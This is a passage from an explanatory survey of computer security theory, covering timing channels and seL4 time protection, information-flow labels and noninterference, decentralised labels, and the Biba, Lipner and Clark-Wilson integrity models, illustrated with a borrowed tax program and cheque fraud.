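Nobody built the system. Proctor and Neumann admitted that they were not certain the disk drives would work, because nobody had tried to make them. Millen suspected that potential sponsors did not want to give up "the comforting cliche that it couldn't be done". The design is a plausible way to avoid covert channels between levels, but there is no evidence of how well it would have performed.

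### Time protection

*Time Protection* describes an attempt to remove timing channels from modern processors while still letting programs take turns on them. It argues that an operating system should prevent programs from affecting each other's timing, just as it prevents them from reading each other's memory. The paper adds this protection to an experimental version of the seL4 kernel, which partitions the hardware that programs use at the same time and resets the hardware that they use in turn.

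It partitions the larger caches by page colouring. A page of memory can occupy only certain places in a cache, and pages that compete for the same places have the same colour. If two groups of programs use pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache. The number of colours is

S / (w × P),

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places in which the cache can put a given piece of data, and P is the page size. The second-level cache on the Intel processor in the study holds 256 kilobytes and has eight such places. With 4-kilobyte pages, it has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. The first-level data cache holds only 32 kilobytes, which leaves one colour and nothing to divide. The kernel therefore has to flush this cache, which means clearing it, whenever it switches between groups.

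The kernel can also be a channel. The researchers gave a sender and a receiver different colours but let them share one copy of the kernel. The sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the receiver checked which parts of the cache the kernel had used. This channel carried 395 bits per second. When each program had its own copy of the kernel, the leak fell from 0.79 bits to 0.0006 bits per signal, and the researchers regarded the channel as closed or negligible. At the same signalling rate, however, the remaining leak would be about 0.3 bits per second. If it is real, it is above the rate at which the Orange Book recommended auditing.

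Flushing creates another channel, because a flush takes longer when the program has changed more data in the cache, and a sender could signal by varying how much it changes. The kernel therefore always waits for the longest time a flush could take. It also blocks interrupts meant for other groups, since a program could use their timing to send a few bits.

The researchers then tested channels through six components inside one processor core. For each, they estimated how much a receiver could learn from one signal. To see how large an estimate chance could produce, they randomly paired the receiver's measurements with signals and recalculated the estimate, repeating this 100 times. The results for the Intel processor, in thousandths of a bit per signal, were as follows:

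| Component | Unprotected | With time protection | Limit for chance results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Store of address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch target predictor | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Branch history predictor | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

Time protection reduced the second-level cache channel by 98 per cent but did not close it. The instruction cache result was very small, though slightly above the limit. On an Arm processor, all six results were within the limit.

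The second-level channel on the Intel processor disappeared when the researchers flushed all the caches and turned off the prefetcher, which loads data before a program asks for it. Clearing everything took up to 0.52 milliseconds per switch, including the time a program then spent reloading its data, compared with 0.027 milliseconds for the first-level caches alone. If the kernel switches every 10 milliseconds, that is about 5 per cent of the processor's time instead of 0.3 per cent. Colouring also prevents programs in different groups from sharing copies of the same code in memory. The researchers describe the overall overhead as low.

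For confinement, the method has a more serious limitation. It does not cover the path to main memory, so the researchers assumed that only one group of programs runs at a time, even on a machine with several cores. If the tax program is running on one core, its author's program cannot run on another. Gligor proposed much the same restriction for machines with several processors. In public clouds, different customers' programs run at the same time and can communicate with the outside world. The researchers considered covert channels impossible to prevent there, and tried only to stop one customer from spying on another who was not cooperating.

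### What the hardware has to provide

An operating system can reset a component only if the processor offers a way to do it. The Intel processor had no instruction for clearing just the first-level caches, so the kernel had to fill them with other data. This workaround relied on undocumented details of how the processor replaces old data, and *Time Protection* calls it brittle and potentially incomplete.

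A formal proof needs firmer guarantees. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) proposes a contract between hardware and software, and argues that the absence of timing channels should be provable on processors that honour it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formally describes time protection and the hardware mechanisms so that researchers can connect them to the existing proof about storage channels in seL4. In 2023, there was still no proof that seL4 was free of timing channels.

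Researchers have also changed the hardware by adding an instruction called `fence.t` to processors based on RISC-V, an open processor design. The instruction lets an operating system reset the state that programs leave behind in a processor core. *A Heterogeneous RISC-V based SoC for Secure Nano-UAV Navigation* (2024) describes a test on a chip for very small drones, running an experimental version of seL4. A sender signaled by using more or less of the first-level data cache. The receiver's timings clearly depended on the signal without `fence.t`, but showed no correlation with the signal when the instruction was used. The instruction added fewer than 320 clock cycles to each switch between programs.

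The first version suited simple cores that execute instructions in order. Faster cores execute them out of order and keep much more internal state. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) adapted the method to one of these, the OpenC910, by combining the instruction with software. They report full protection against timing channels in the core, with a performance loss of 1.0 per cent. With a loss that small, closing the channels between programs that take turns on a core looks practical, provided that manufacturers build in the necessary support. Resetting a core does not help when the tax program and its author's program run on different cores at the same time, because they still compete for access to memory.

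## Can a system track where information flows inside and between programs?

A system can track information flows quite closely, and a compiler can reject a program that leaks secrets before it runs. These methods also reject some harmless programs. Nobody can apply them strictly, because useful programs have to release some information that depends on secrets.

The Bell–LaPadula rules do not cover what happens inside a process. Once the tax program has the borrower's income records open, it may write only to files that are at least as secret as those records. Even a note of which year's tax rates it used must go in such a file, though the note reveals nothing about anyone's income. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) points out that such rules require every input to be allowed to flow to every output, even if an output depends on only some of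 the inputs. A system can treat the outputs differently only if it examines how the program computes them.

### Labels that join

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, set out the rules for doing this. Every object has a security class, and an object can be as large as a file or as small as a single variable. Information flows from a to b if information in a affects the value of b. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow into class B. Anything a program computes from data in both classes belongs to their join, A ⊕ B. A program may therefore compute b from a₁ to aₙ only if

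class(a₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(aₙ) → class(b).

One of Denning's examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. The topics work like the categories in a military label, and the join of two classes has the topics of both. A table compiled from medical and financial records belongs to the class {medical, financial}, so a program may not put it in a file whose class is only {medical}.

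Denning derived the rules from what programs can do. If a policy let data go from a to b and from b to c, but not from a to c, a program could make the forbidden copy in two steps. If the policy let a program store a + b in c, but not a alone, the program could set b to 0 so that the sum equaled a. And if a and b may each flow into c, a program can copy them there separately and then combine them, so the policy must also let their join flow there.

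Together with a few harmless assumptions, these arguments imply that the set of classes is a lattice, a partial order in which any two classes have a least upper bound (their join) and a greatest lower bound. Permitted steps then never add up to a forbidden flow, so a system can check one step at a time. Access matrices lack this advantage. Denning cites a proof that, in general, no procedure can decide whether a right in such a matrix will leak to a given process.

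### A secret that decides a branch

The following program never copies the borrower's income. The variable `income` is High, while the variable `over` and the file `notes` are Low.

```
1  over := 0
2  if income > 50000 then
3      over := 1
4  output over to notes
```

If the author finds a 1 in the notes file, he or she learns that the borrower earns more than 50,000 dollars. A 0 shows that the borrower earns 50,000 dollars or less, even though line 3 did not run. Denning calls this an implicit flow, whereas copying a value or computing with it causes an explicit flow. With sixteen such tests, each halving the remaining range, the program could reveal the exact amount of any whole-dollar income up to 65,535 dollars.

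Denning and Denning's method checks both kinds of flow while the compiler translates the program. The programmer declares a class for every variable. For a branch, the compiler takes the variables in the condition, x₁ to xₘ, and the variables that the branch could change, y₁ to yₙ, and requires that

class(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ class(xₘ) → class(y₁) ⊗ … ⊗ class(yₙ),

where ⊗ is the greatest lower bound. This single comparison replaces a separate check for every pair of variables. Loops follow the same rule. The table shows the checks for the four-line program, first as written and then with `over` declared High.

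| Flow | `over` is Low | `over` is High |
|---|---|---|
| Line 1: constant to `over` | passes | passes |
| Line 3: constant to `over` | passes | passes |
| Lines 2–3: `income` to `over` | High → Low, fails | High → High, passes |
| Line 4: `over` to `notes` | passes | High → Low, fails |

As written, the program passes every check except the one for branches. Declaring `over` High only moves the failure to line 4.

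### Labels that change as the program runs

A system could instead track labels during execution. J. S. Fenton designed an abstract computer, the Data Mark Machine, that also labels the program's current position. When the program enters a branch that depends on High data, its position's label becomes High, and the machine blocks all assignments to Low variables until the branch ends. Fenton proved that this prevents implicit flows if the variables' labels are fixed.

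Fenton showed with an example that it is not enough for a variable's label to change with its contents. In the example, a is High, and b and c both start as false and Low.

```
1  if not a then c := true
2  if not c then b := true
```

| | If a is true | If a is false |
|---|---|---|
| After line 1 | c is false and Low | c is true and High |
| After line 2 | b is true and Low | b is false and Low |

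Either way, b ends up equal to a but with a Low label. The machine raises a label only when it carries out an assignment, so it misses what a skipped assignment reveals. In Denning's solution, the compiler works out in advance which variables each branch could change and adds instructions that raise their labels whether or not the assignments happen.

Refusing operations at run time can also leak information. A Trojan horse could encode a secret number by attempting that many forbidden operations, and its author might be able to read the number from the record of failures. Certifying the program before it runs avoids this leak.

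### What certification rejects and what it misses

The compiler checks the flows that a program specifies, whether or not they can happen. If z is not allowed to flow to y, the compiler rejects `if x = 0 then if x ≠ 0 then y := z`, although the program can never reach the assignment. No compiler could avoid all such mistakes. Denning and Denning show that a compiler that identified exactly the leaking programs could also determine whether any given computation finishes, which is known to be impossible. Millen recalls that people called false alarms of this kind "formal flows".

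The method can also miss real leaks. Denning and Denning give the example of a program that repeatedly adds a secret number to a High total and, after each addition, writes the number of additions so far to a Low file. Every assignment passes the check, but eventually the total becomes too large for the machine to store and the program stops. If the secret is 50,000 and the largest number the machine can store is 2,147,483,647, the last count in the file is 42,949. Dividing the machine's limit by that count gives about 50,001, which is very close to the secret. Denning and Denning proposed turning off such error stops unless the program declares how it will handle them, so that the compiler can check the resulting flows. The method does not cover flows through running time or power consumption.

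Certification is more useful to the borrower of the tax program than Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep nothing between calls. A certified program can remember details that are not confidential, such as the borrower's preferred page layout, but nothing that depends on income. It may call only procedures that are themselves confined. The program's author would have to submit the code to a compiler that the borrower trusts, but the borrower would not need to see the code.

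### Noninterference

Instead of following each flow, Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined security by what users can see. Let w be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who gave it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after the system has carried them out. Let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands from High users. High users do not interfere with Low users if, for every sequence w and every Low user u,

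out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u).

The original definition applies to any two groups of users and can be limited to certain commands. In a system with many levels, the condition must hold for every pair of groups between which information may not flow.

In a simple example, a machine lets users do nothing except create processes. Low users see the number of the latest process that the machine lets them know about. Suppose a Low user creates a process, then a High user creates one, and then the Low user creates another.

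| | Low sees after all three commands | Low sees after purging the High command |
|---|---|---|
| One series of numbers for everyone | 3 | 2 |
| A separate series for each level | 2 | 2 |

The machine with one series fails, because a High user can change the number that Low users see. This is the process-identifier channel from Gligor's handbook. The machine with separate series passes for every possible sequence, because the number that Low users see always equals the number of Low commands, and purging removes none of them.

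System Z also fails noninterference, although it satisfies all three Bell–LaPadula properties. Deleting the commands with which the borrower wrote the income records changes what the program's author reads. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, considers this the main advantage of noninterference. Access-control models describe a mechanism, whereas noninterference states the result that the mechanism should achieve.

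### Unwinding

A machine can receive infinitely many sequences of commands, so nobody can test them all. Unwinding conditions replace this task with checks on single commands. For each user u, the analyst decides which states of the machine look the same to u. Rushby then requires three things:

1. If two states look the same to u, any command from u produces the same output in both.
2. If two states look the same to u, they still look the same after the machine carries out the same command in both.
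3. A command from somebody who may not interfere with u leaves the machine in a state that looks the same to u as before.

Comparing a run of the full sequence with a run of the purged sequence shows why this is enough. Both runs start in the same state. When the next command is in both sequences, condition 2 keeps the two states looking the same to u. When it is only in the full sequence, condition 3 keeps them looking the same. At the end, condition 1 guarantees that u sees the same output.

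On the machine with separate series, two states look the same to a Low user if the Low series has reached the same number in both. High commands never change that number, so all three conditions hold. On the machine with one series, condition 1 requires the Low user's view to include the shared number. But every High command changes that number, so condition 3 fails.

The argument is an induction, like the proof of the Basic Security Theorem, but McLean's objection to that theorem does not apply here because the argument's conclusion is about what users see.

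The difficult part is choosing which states look the same. Millen notes that an analyst who cannot find the best choice gets false alarms again. Rushby proved that for ordinary multilevel policies a suitable choice exists whenever the system is secure, but his proof does not give a method for finding it.

### Secure parts, insecure whole

Designers want to verify a large system one part at a time, especially if it contains trusted programs such as a print spooler. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) explains that noninterference, as Goguen and Meseguer defined it, is not enough because it applies only to deterministic systems, whose inputs determine their outputs. When several programs run at once, the same inputs can produce different outputs depending on the order in which the programs' steps run.

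Sutherland's deducibility security covers these cases. It requires that Low users never be able to rule out any possible sequence of High inputs based on what they see. But two systems that each meet this requirement may violate it when connected to each other.

Suppose two components, A and B, exchange High messages all day, and High users also send messages to A. Each component decides at random how many messages to send to the other. At the end of the day, each shows Low users whether the total number of High messages it sent and received was odd or even.

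| | Number of messages | Included in A's total | Included in B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High users to A | 3 | yes | no |
| A to B | 2 | yes | yes |
| B to A | 4 | yes | yes |
| Total | | 9 (odd) | 6 (even) |

Each component is secure on its own by Sutherland's definition. Low users do not know how many messages A sent to B, so an odd total at A is consistent with any number of messages from High users. The same goes for B and the messages it receives. But when the components are connected, the messages between them add the same amount to both totals. One total is odd and the other even exactly when the High users sent an odd number of messages, so a Trojan horse can send one bit a day.

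Daryl McCullough, who had drawn attention to the problem, proposed a property called restrictiveness, which roughly means that a High input must never change what Low users could see from that moment on. Component A violates this because one message just before the end of the day turns an odd total into an even one. McCullough's *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) showed that connecting restrictive systems always produces a restrictive system.

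Another solution is to restrict the connections between systems. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference is preserved when systems are connected without feedback, and gave a method for connecting systems that do have feedback. In the example, the leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its messages to somebody else, Low users could not separate the number of those messages from the number that High users sent to A.

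### Why every useful system needs exceptions

When a login program rejects a guess, the person guessing learns that the secret password is something else. If the password is a four-digit code, a wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 possibilities. Noninterference still forbids this, just as it forbids printing the code on the screen, because in both cases the output depends on the secret.

Strict rules also cause label creep. Denning and Denning describe the problem for a library procedure, such as a sorting routine, that has to accept data of any class. The programmer must declare its inputs High, so its output is also High, even when it sorts an Unclassified list. The library could include a separate version for every combination of classes, but a system such as ADEPT-50 had far too many levels for that. Denning and Denning preferred to forbid the procedure to write anywhere but its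 output, and to give that output the join of the labels on the actual inputs, so that a sorted Unclassified list stays Unclassified.

This prevents the procedure from adding to the creep, but data still accumulate labels when they are combined from different sources. A summary that draws on ten departments' files gets all ten categories, even if it contains only an average, and perhaps nobody is cleared to read it. Somebody eventually has to lower the label.

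Declassification lets a particular computation release information that the policy would otherwise keep secret. A login program, for example, may reveal whether the password entered matches the stored one, but nothing else about the stored password. Goguen and Meseguer thought it unnecessarily dangerous to exempt trusted programs from the policy completely, and preferred to state exactly what each one may do. Rushby's version of noninterference can express such a policy. For example, it can allow information to go from Top Secret to a program called the downgrader, and from the downgrader to Confidential, but not directly from Top Secret to Confidential. This flow relation is deliberately intransitive, unlike Denning's. It ensures that Top Secret information reaches Confidential only through the downgrader, but not that the downgrader releases the right information.

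### Owners who release their own data

In a military system, a central authority defines the labels and decides who may lower them. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed a decentralised label model in 1997, in which each owner of data controls part of the label. Shmatikov explains the notation in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. The label {Alice: Bob, Eve} means that Alice owns the data and lets Bob and Eve read them. With {Alice: Charles; Bob: Charles}, Alice and Bob both own the data, and only Charles may read them. When a program combines data, the result carries all the owners' policies. Owners can relax their own policies but not anyone else's.

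This suits the tax program, whose author may have private tables to protect. The income records are labeled {borrower: }, so only the borrower can read them, and the tables are labeled {author: }.

1. The program calculates the return from both, so the return is {borrower: ; author: }. For the moment, neither of them may read it.
2. The author has authorised the program to remove the author's policy from finished returns. The label becomes {borrower: }, and the borrower can read the return.
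3. If the program tries to send the income records to the author, the system refuses, because only the borrower can relax the borrower's policy.

The model therefore protects the author as well as the borrower. Lampson had set aside the problem of protecting the author. The author still has to decide whether a finished return reveals too much about the tables.

Jif, an extension of Java, includes these labels in the types of variables and checks them mostly at compile time. Shmatikov notes that Jif does not control timing channels, which its designers left out for practicality, and does not support threads.

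A program may also declassify at the wrong time. In one of Shmatikov's examples, a program releases Alice's data to Bob if the variable `Paid` equals 10. If Bob can change `Paid`, he can get the data without paying, even though the program does what Alice authorised. Robust declassification prevents this by requiring the conditions for a release to depend only on data whose integrity Alice trusts.

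### Labels on whole processes

Jif can check only programs written in Jif. Three research operating systems from the following decade, Asbestos, HiStar and Flume, applied decentralised labels to processes and files, so they could confine uncertified programs. Ordinary programs could create new categories of secrecy without asking an administrator. Flume's term for such a category is a tag. The borrower could run the tax program on Flume as follows.

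1. A small program that the borrower trusts creates a new tag, t, and puts it on the income records. It keeps the right to remove t.
2. It starts the tax program with t in its label but without the right to remove it. The tax program can now read the records.
3. The tax program tries to write to the author's notes file and then to open a network connection. Neither has t, so the system refuses both requests.
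4. The tax program sends the return to the trusted program, which removes t and displays the return on the borrower's screen.

The borrower has to trust the operating system and the small program, but not the tax program. Implicit flows inside the tax program do not matter here because, as Denning had observed of earlier systems that controlled access by process, information can get from one file to another only if it may flow into the process and then out again. The disadvantage, which certification was meant to avoid, is that everything the tax program writes has to carry t, including the harmless note about tax rates.

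In Asbestos, a process's label could rise automatically when it received a message. HiStar and Flume made processes request such changes explicitly, because an automatic change can itself carry information, as it does under the high-water mark. Flume ran on top of Linux, so programs could keep using a familiar system, but it sent many requests through a separate monitor, which made programs slower.

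### A proof for a working kernel

All these systems depend on a kernel that enforces the labels correctly. In 2013 Toby Murray and colleagues published a machine-checked proof of information-flow security for seL4, the small kernel that researchers later used to test time protection. Their proof covers the kernel's C code, while the flow-analysis tools of the 1980s mostly examined specifications.

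Murray and colleagues proved a form of noninterference that, like Rushby's, allows intransitive policies. An administrator divides the system into partitions and gives each one only the access that the policy permits. The theorem guarantees that a partition can learn about another only along permitted routes, and it covers leaks through the kernel's stored data. It therefore rules out a shared kernel quota that lets one partition signal to another against the policy. The result depends on correct hardware, a correct compiler and a suitable configuration. It also does not limit what a program on a permitted route, such as a downgrader, releases.

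The proof does not cover timing. It compares what a partition can observe in the model's states, but the model does not record how long the processor takes to move between states. If the tax program slows down its author's program by filling a shared cache, runs with and without the slowdown can look identical in the model, even though the author's program can measure the difference with a clock.

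## What stops an untrusted program from corrupting data?

Access rules can stop a program from changing data that are more trusted than the program, and from acting on data that are less trusted. They cannot ensure that a trusted program makes the right change. For that, businesses rely on procedures checked in advance and on dividing each job among several people.

Gligor gives the example of an accounts-payable program that prints payees' names on signed cheques. Suppose its programmer added a few lines that print an extra cheque each month, made out to the programmer. The program copies no confidential file and writes only at its own secrecy level, so the Bell–LaPadula rules permit everything it does. Because such failures leave evidence, Lampson worried about them less than about leaks. But the evidence here is a bank statement, which may arrive after the programmer has cashed the cheque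 and left.

### Biba's two rules

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (MITRE, 1977) set out the first formal rules against corrupting data. Every subject and object gets an integrity level in addition to its secrecy level. An object's integrity level reflects the damage that sabotaging it could do, and a subject's reflects how far the organisation trusts its user not to sabotage anything. Biba's example is a database of interstate transport routes that many harmless programs use, but that military logistics programs depend on in an emergency. Almost everyone should be able to read it, but almost nobody should be able to change it, so it needs separate secrecy and integrity levels.

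Biba's strict integrity policy has two main rules. If il(x) is the integrity level of x, then

- a subject s may read an object o only if il(o) ≥ il(s), and
- a subject s may write to an object o only if il(s) ≥ il(o).

A third rule lets a process call another only if the caller's level is at least as high, because a call changes what the other process does. Running a program counts as reading it.

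These rules stop the borrowed tax program from altering last year's income records while it correctly works out this year's tax, a problem the Bell–LaPadula model left open. Suppose the records have High integrity and the program, which came from a stranger, has Low integrity. A High process may not run the program, so the borrower has to start a Low process, which can read the records but not change them. The drawback is that the finished return is also Low, so a High program that files returns with the tax office may not read it.

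The MITRE report proves that the rules also work over long chains. Suppose process s₁ reads object o₁ and writes to o₂, then s₂ reads o₂ and writes to o₃, and so on. The read and write rules alternate to give

il(o₁) ≥ il(s₁) ≥ il(o₂) ≥ il(s₂) ≥ il(o₃) ≥ …

Information can therefore never end up in an object more trusted than the one it came from.

### One payment under three policies

Biba also described two less restrictive policies. The ring policy, which takes its name from the rings of privilege in the Multics hardware, keeps the write rule but lets a subject read anything. The low-water-mark policy also lets a subject read anything, but lowers the subject's level when it reads something less trusted:

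new il(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

This is the opposite of the high-water mark in ADEPT-50, which raised levels.

In Gligor's example, the accounts-payable program and the cheque printer have the same integrity level, which we can call High. Suppose the payments file is also High, and an outsider has put a false invoice in a Low file.

| Event | Strict integrity | Ring | Low-water mark |
|---|---|---|---|
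| The outsider's Low process tries to change the payments file | refused | refused | refused |
| The accounts-payable program tries to read the false invoice | refused | allowed | allowed, but the program becomes Low |
| The program then tries to print a cheque | allowed, using only High data | allowed, perhaps for the false invoice | refused |
| The program's own code adds a cheque for its author | allowed | allowed | allowed |

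Under the ring policy, an outsider who can't write to the payments file may still get the program to misuse its authority and write to it, so the program has to check everything it reads. Under the low-water mark, the false invoice does no damage, but after reading it the program can't print cheques, even for genuine invoices, until somebody restarts it. The MITRE report calls this "rather disagreeable behavior", because a program can accidentally cut off its own access to files it needs.

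Lecture slides from Purdue University distinguish the policies by what each assumes about the subject. The ring policy assumes the subject can process unreliable inputs correctly. The low-water mark policy assumes the subject will not introduce errors of its own but may pick them up from what it reads.

Biba also considered lowering an object's level when a less trusted subject writes to it. The outsider could then change the payments file, and the file would become Low. The change would be visible but not prevented, and in time every file might fall to the lowest level. A milder version only records how far each file's level would have fallen, without blocking any access. Biba thought such a record could help administrators who had little reason to expect an attack.

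Biba recommended strict integrity for the secure version of Multics because that policy gave the most protection and was easy to understand. The ring policy was the alternative for organisations that found strict integrity too cumbersome.

None of the policies stops the extra cheque in the last row of the table, because the program has the right level for everything it does. Strict integrity should keep out a program from an untrusted source, but only if somebody has labelled it Low. Gligor's program runs at the trusted level although nobody has verified its code.

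A Trojan horse in such a program can also take instructions from a less trusted process at a lower level. Gligor describes how the Trojan horse first sends that process a message, which the rules allow, to say that it is ready. The process then replies through a covert channel, such as a shared disk quota. Fourteen bits are enough to name any of 10,000 payees, so the person at the lower level can decide who gets paid. The Trojan horse is the receiver here, whereas it was the sender in the earlier examples of covert channels.

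### The mirror image of Bell–LaPadula

Strict integrity is the Bell–LaPadula model with the order of its levels reversed, as Ray (2018) shows in lecture slides. A process may therefore read from higher levels and write to lower ones.

A system that enforces both secrecy and integrity has to compare the two kinds of levels separately. The MITRE report describes what a subject may do to an object in each case.

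| | Subject's secrecy level is lower | Secrecy levels are equal | Subject's secrecy level is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject's integrity level is lower** | nothing | read | read |
| **Integrity levels are equal** | write | read and write | read |
| **Subject's integrity level is higher** | write | write | nothing |

If an organisation uses one label for both purposes, the two comparisons always have the same result. Only the diagonal from top left to bottom right remains, so a subject can use only objects at its own level. A Secret process could not even read an Unclassified telephone directory, because the directory would be less trusted than the process. Ray concludes that no information would flow between levels, and that the two kinds of label must be independent.

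Separate labels avoid this. Biba noted that pairs of secrecy and integrity levels are still partially ordered, so the technique MITRE had developed for verifying the secrecy rules would work for both together. But separate labels make files harder to organise. Anyone who can rename a directory can replace the payments file with another of the same name, so a directory must have at least as high an integrity level as the files in it. The secrecy rules also require a file to be at least as secret as its directory. Files can therefore only become more secret and less trusted further down the file system.

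### Lipner's version for business

In *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications*, Lipner (1982) applied both sets of labels to an ordinary company. The company mainly wanted clerks to use the production programs but not write their own, and programmers to write programs but not access the live accounts. A simplified version of his scheme needs two categories, production and development, and two integrity levels.

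| | Secrecy label | Integrity label |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks | {production} | (Low, {production}) |
| Programmers | {development} | (Low, {development}) |
| Production programs | {production} | (High, {production}) |
| Live accounts | {production} | (Low, {production}) |

A clerk can run a production program but cannot alter it, because the program is more trusted than the clerk. The clerk can read and change the live accounts, whose labels match the clerk's own. A programmer cannot read or change those accounts, because the development category does not include production. When a new program is ready, someone with special authority has to relabel it, and the company can test the program and record the change at that point.

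Lipner thus showed that rules designed for military secrets could keep programmers away from a company's money, but the rules did not control what a clerk did with the accounts. A clerk who is allowed to change the payments file can do so with any production program that can open it. If one of those programs is a text editor, the clerk can type in a payment.

### Clark and Wilson

David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney took up this problem in a 1987 paper comparing commercial and military security policies. They argued that companies cared more about preventing fraud and error than disclosure, and had developed methods for doing so long before computers. One was the well-formed transaction, which lets people change data only in ways that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who records a payment has to make two matching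 entries. Bookkeepers also wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries, so that anyone could reconstruct what had happened.

The other method was separation of duty, which divides a job into steps that different people must carry out. It is meant to keep the records in agreement with the outside world, since the computer can't check whether a delivery has arrived.

Clark and Wilson turned these methods into a model with four elements. A constrained data item is one whose integrity the system protects, such as the payments file. An unconstrained data item is any other data, such as an invoice that has just arrived by email. A transformation procedure is a program that may change constrained items, and an integrity verification procedure checks that they are in a valid state. Nine rules connect these elements. People have to certify that the system meets the five C rules, and the computer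 enforces the four E rules.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| C1 | The verification procedures correctly establish whether all constrained items are valid. |
| C2 | Each transformation procedure takes valid items to another valid state. The certifier lists the items on which it may work. |
| C3 | The permissions given to users keep duties separate. |
| C4 | Each transformation procedure writes enough in a log to reconstruct what it did. It can add to the log but not erase it. |
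| C5 | A procedure that accepts unconstrained data either turns them into valid constrained data or rejects them, whatever they contain. |
| E1 | Only certified procedures can change constrained items, and only the items on their lists. |
| E2 | A user can run a procedure on a set of items only if the system's list contains that combination of user, procedure and items. |
| E3 | The system authenticates each user who tries to run a procedure. |
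| E4 | Only somebody entitled to certify a procedure can change its lists, and that person may not run it. |

C1 and C2 rest on another induction. If the data are valid when the company checks them, and every permitted procedure keeps them valid, they stay valid. As with the Basic Security Theorem, the argument works for any definition of "valid", so it is only as useful as the definition the company chooses.

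### From order to payment

Clark and Wilson used purchasing as an example of separate duties. Suppose a company wants ten chairs at 120 dollars each. The company's list for rule E2 contains these combinations, and every procedure can also add to the log.

| User | Procedure | Constrained items |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | place order | supplier register, orders |
| Storekeeper | record delivery | orders, deliveries |
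| Invoice clerk | enter invoice | supplier register, invoices |
| Cashier | pay invoice | orders, deliveries, invoices, accounts |

1. The buyer logs in (E3) and asks to place an order. The system finds the combination on its list (E2) and runs the procedure, which refuses any supplier that is not in the register (C2). It records the order and the buyer's name in the log (C4).
2. The chairs arrive. The storekeeper counts them and types in "10". This is unconstrained data until the procedure has checked that it is a possible quantity for that order (C5).
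3. The supplier emails an invoice for twelve chairs, or 1,440 dollars. The invoice clerk enters it. The procedure accepts it as a valid record of what the supplier has billed, which does not mean that the company owes the money.
4. The cashier asks to pay. The procedure finds that the invoice does not match the order and the delivery, and refuses. The supplier sends a corrected invoice, and the procedure pays 1,200 dollars. It takes this amount off both the bank balance and the company's debt to the supplier.
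5. At the end of the month, an auditor runs the verification procedure to check that the accounts balance (C1). The auditor also counts the chairs and compares the accounts with the bank statement.

The last step is possible because the records describe things outside the computer. *Commercial Security*, a set of lecture notes from Cambridge, points out that a stock list and a set of ledgers each have a physical counterpart that somebody can count.

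Rule E1 prevents the buyer from opening the orders in a text editor, and E4 prevents the cashier from adding the buyer's procedures to the cashier's own permissions. If one person could do all four jobs, that person could order chairs from an imaginary company, report their arrival and pay for them. With the jobs divided, the buyer needs accomplices to do this. Clark and Wilson suggested that a company could also assign tasks at random, so that people planning a fraud could not count on working together.

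The list for E2 doesn't completely separate duties, because it records what people may do in general, not what they have already done. A small company might want one employee to place some orders and pay for others, but never to do both for the same order. The list would have to include both permissions, so it couldn't stop the employee from paying for an order they had placed. The payment procedure could check that someone else placed the order, but the certifier would then have to make sure that it does so correctly.

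### How far each model protects the accounts

*Integrity in Automated Information Systems* (Mayfield, Roskos and colleagues, 1991) lists three goals: preventing unauthorised changes, preventing improper changes by authorised people, and keeping data consistent, both internally and with the outside world. It finds that Biba's model addresses the first. The purchasing example shows why the other two matter, since the cashier is authorised to make payments but could make the wrong ones.

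Biba's MITRE report defines integrity as keeping to a code of behaviour, whether or not that code is a good one. It assumes that somebody outside the system has already established that a program works properly, and its rules are meant to keep others from subverting the program afterwards. Biba states that the rules have little effect on accidental errors. This division of labour is reasonable, but the purchaser of the accounts-payable program still has to find out what the program does.

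It is also unclear how to choose integrity labels. Mayfield and colleagues point out that the military had established criteria for classifying people and information as Secret, but nobody had comparable criteria for integrity. They thought that ranking the quality of data and people on a single scale was unsuitable for most practical problems. Biba had suggested that a person's security clearance could guide both their secrecy and integrity labels, because somebody trusted not to reveal information was unlikely to sabotage it. That may be true of foreign spies, but not of embezzlers, who may steal from accounts without disclosing anything about them.

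Biba's labels can also only go down. A company receives almost all its information from outside, in orders, deliveries and invoices, and under strict integrity none of it could reach the trusted accounts. Some program must therefore be allowed to read Low data and write High data, which is the integrity counterpart of declassification. Biba's rules include no condition for doing this safely. Rule C5 adds one by requiring the program to cope with any input.

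The two approaches can be combined. In 1988 Theodore Lee and William Shockley separately proposed enforcing Clark and Wilson's rules with integrity labels. A transformation procedure would be exempt from the label rules only when raising data from one particular category to another. Existing secure systems could then enforce much of Clark and Wilson's model. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain had gone further in 1985 by proposing to replace the scale of integrity levels with a table of which kinds of program may read and write which kinds of data. With such a table, a system can ensure that an invoice reaches the accounts only through the program that checks it, and nobody has to decide whether that program ranks above or below the invoice clerk.

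Clark and Wilson's own model depends on certification. Their rules include no method for showing that a procedure is correct, and C5 requires it to be correct even for inputs that nobody has thought of. If the certifier overlooks the lines that print an extra cheque, the system will run the program for the right user on the right data. Rule C4 relies on certification too, so the program might also leave the cheque out of the log, and then only the comparison with the bank statement would reveal the theft.

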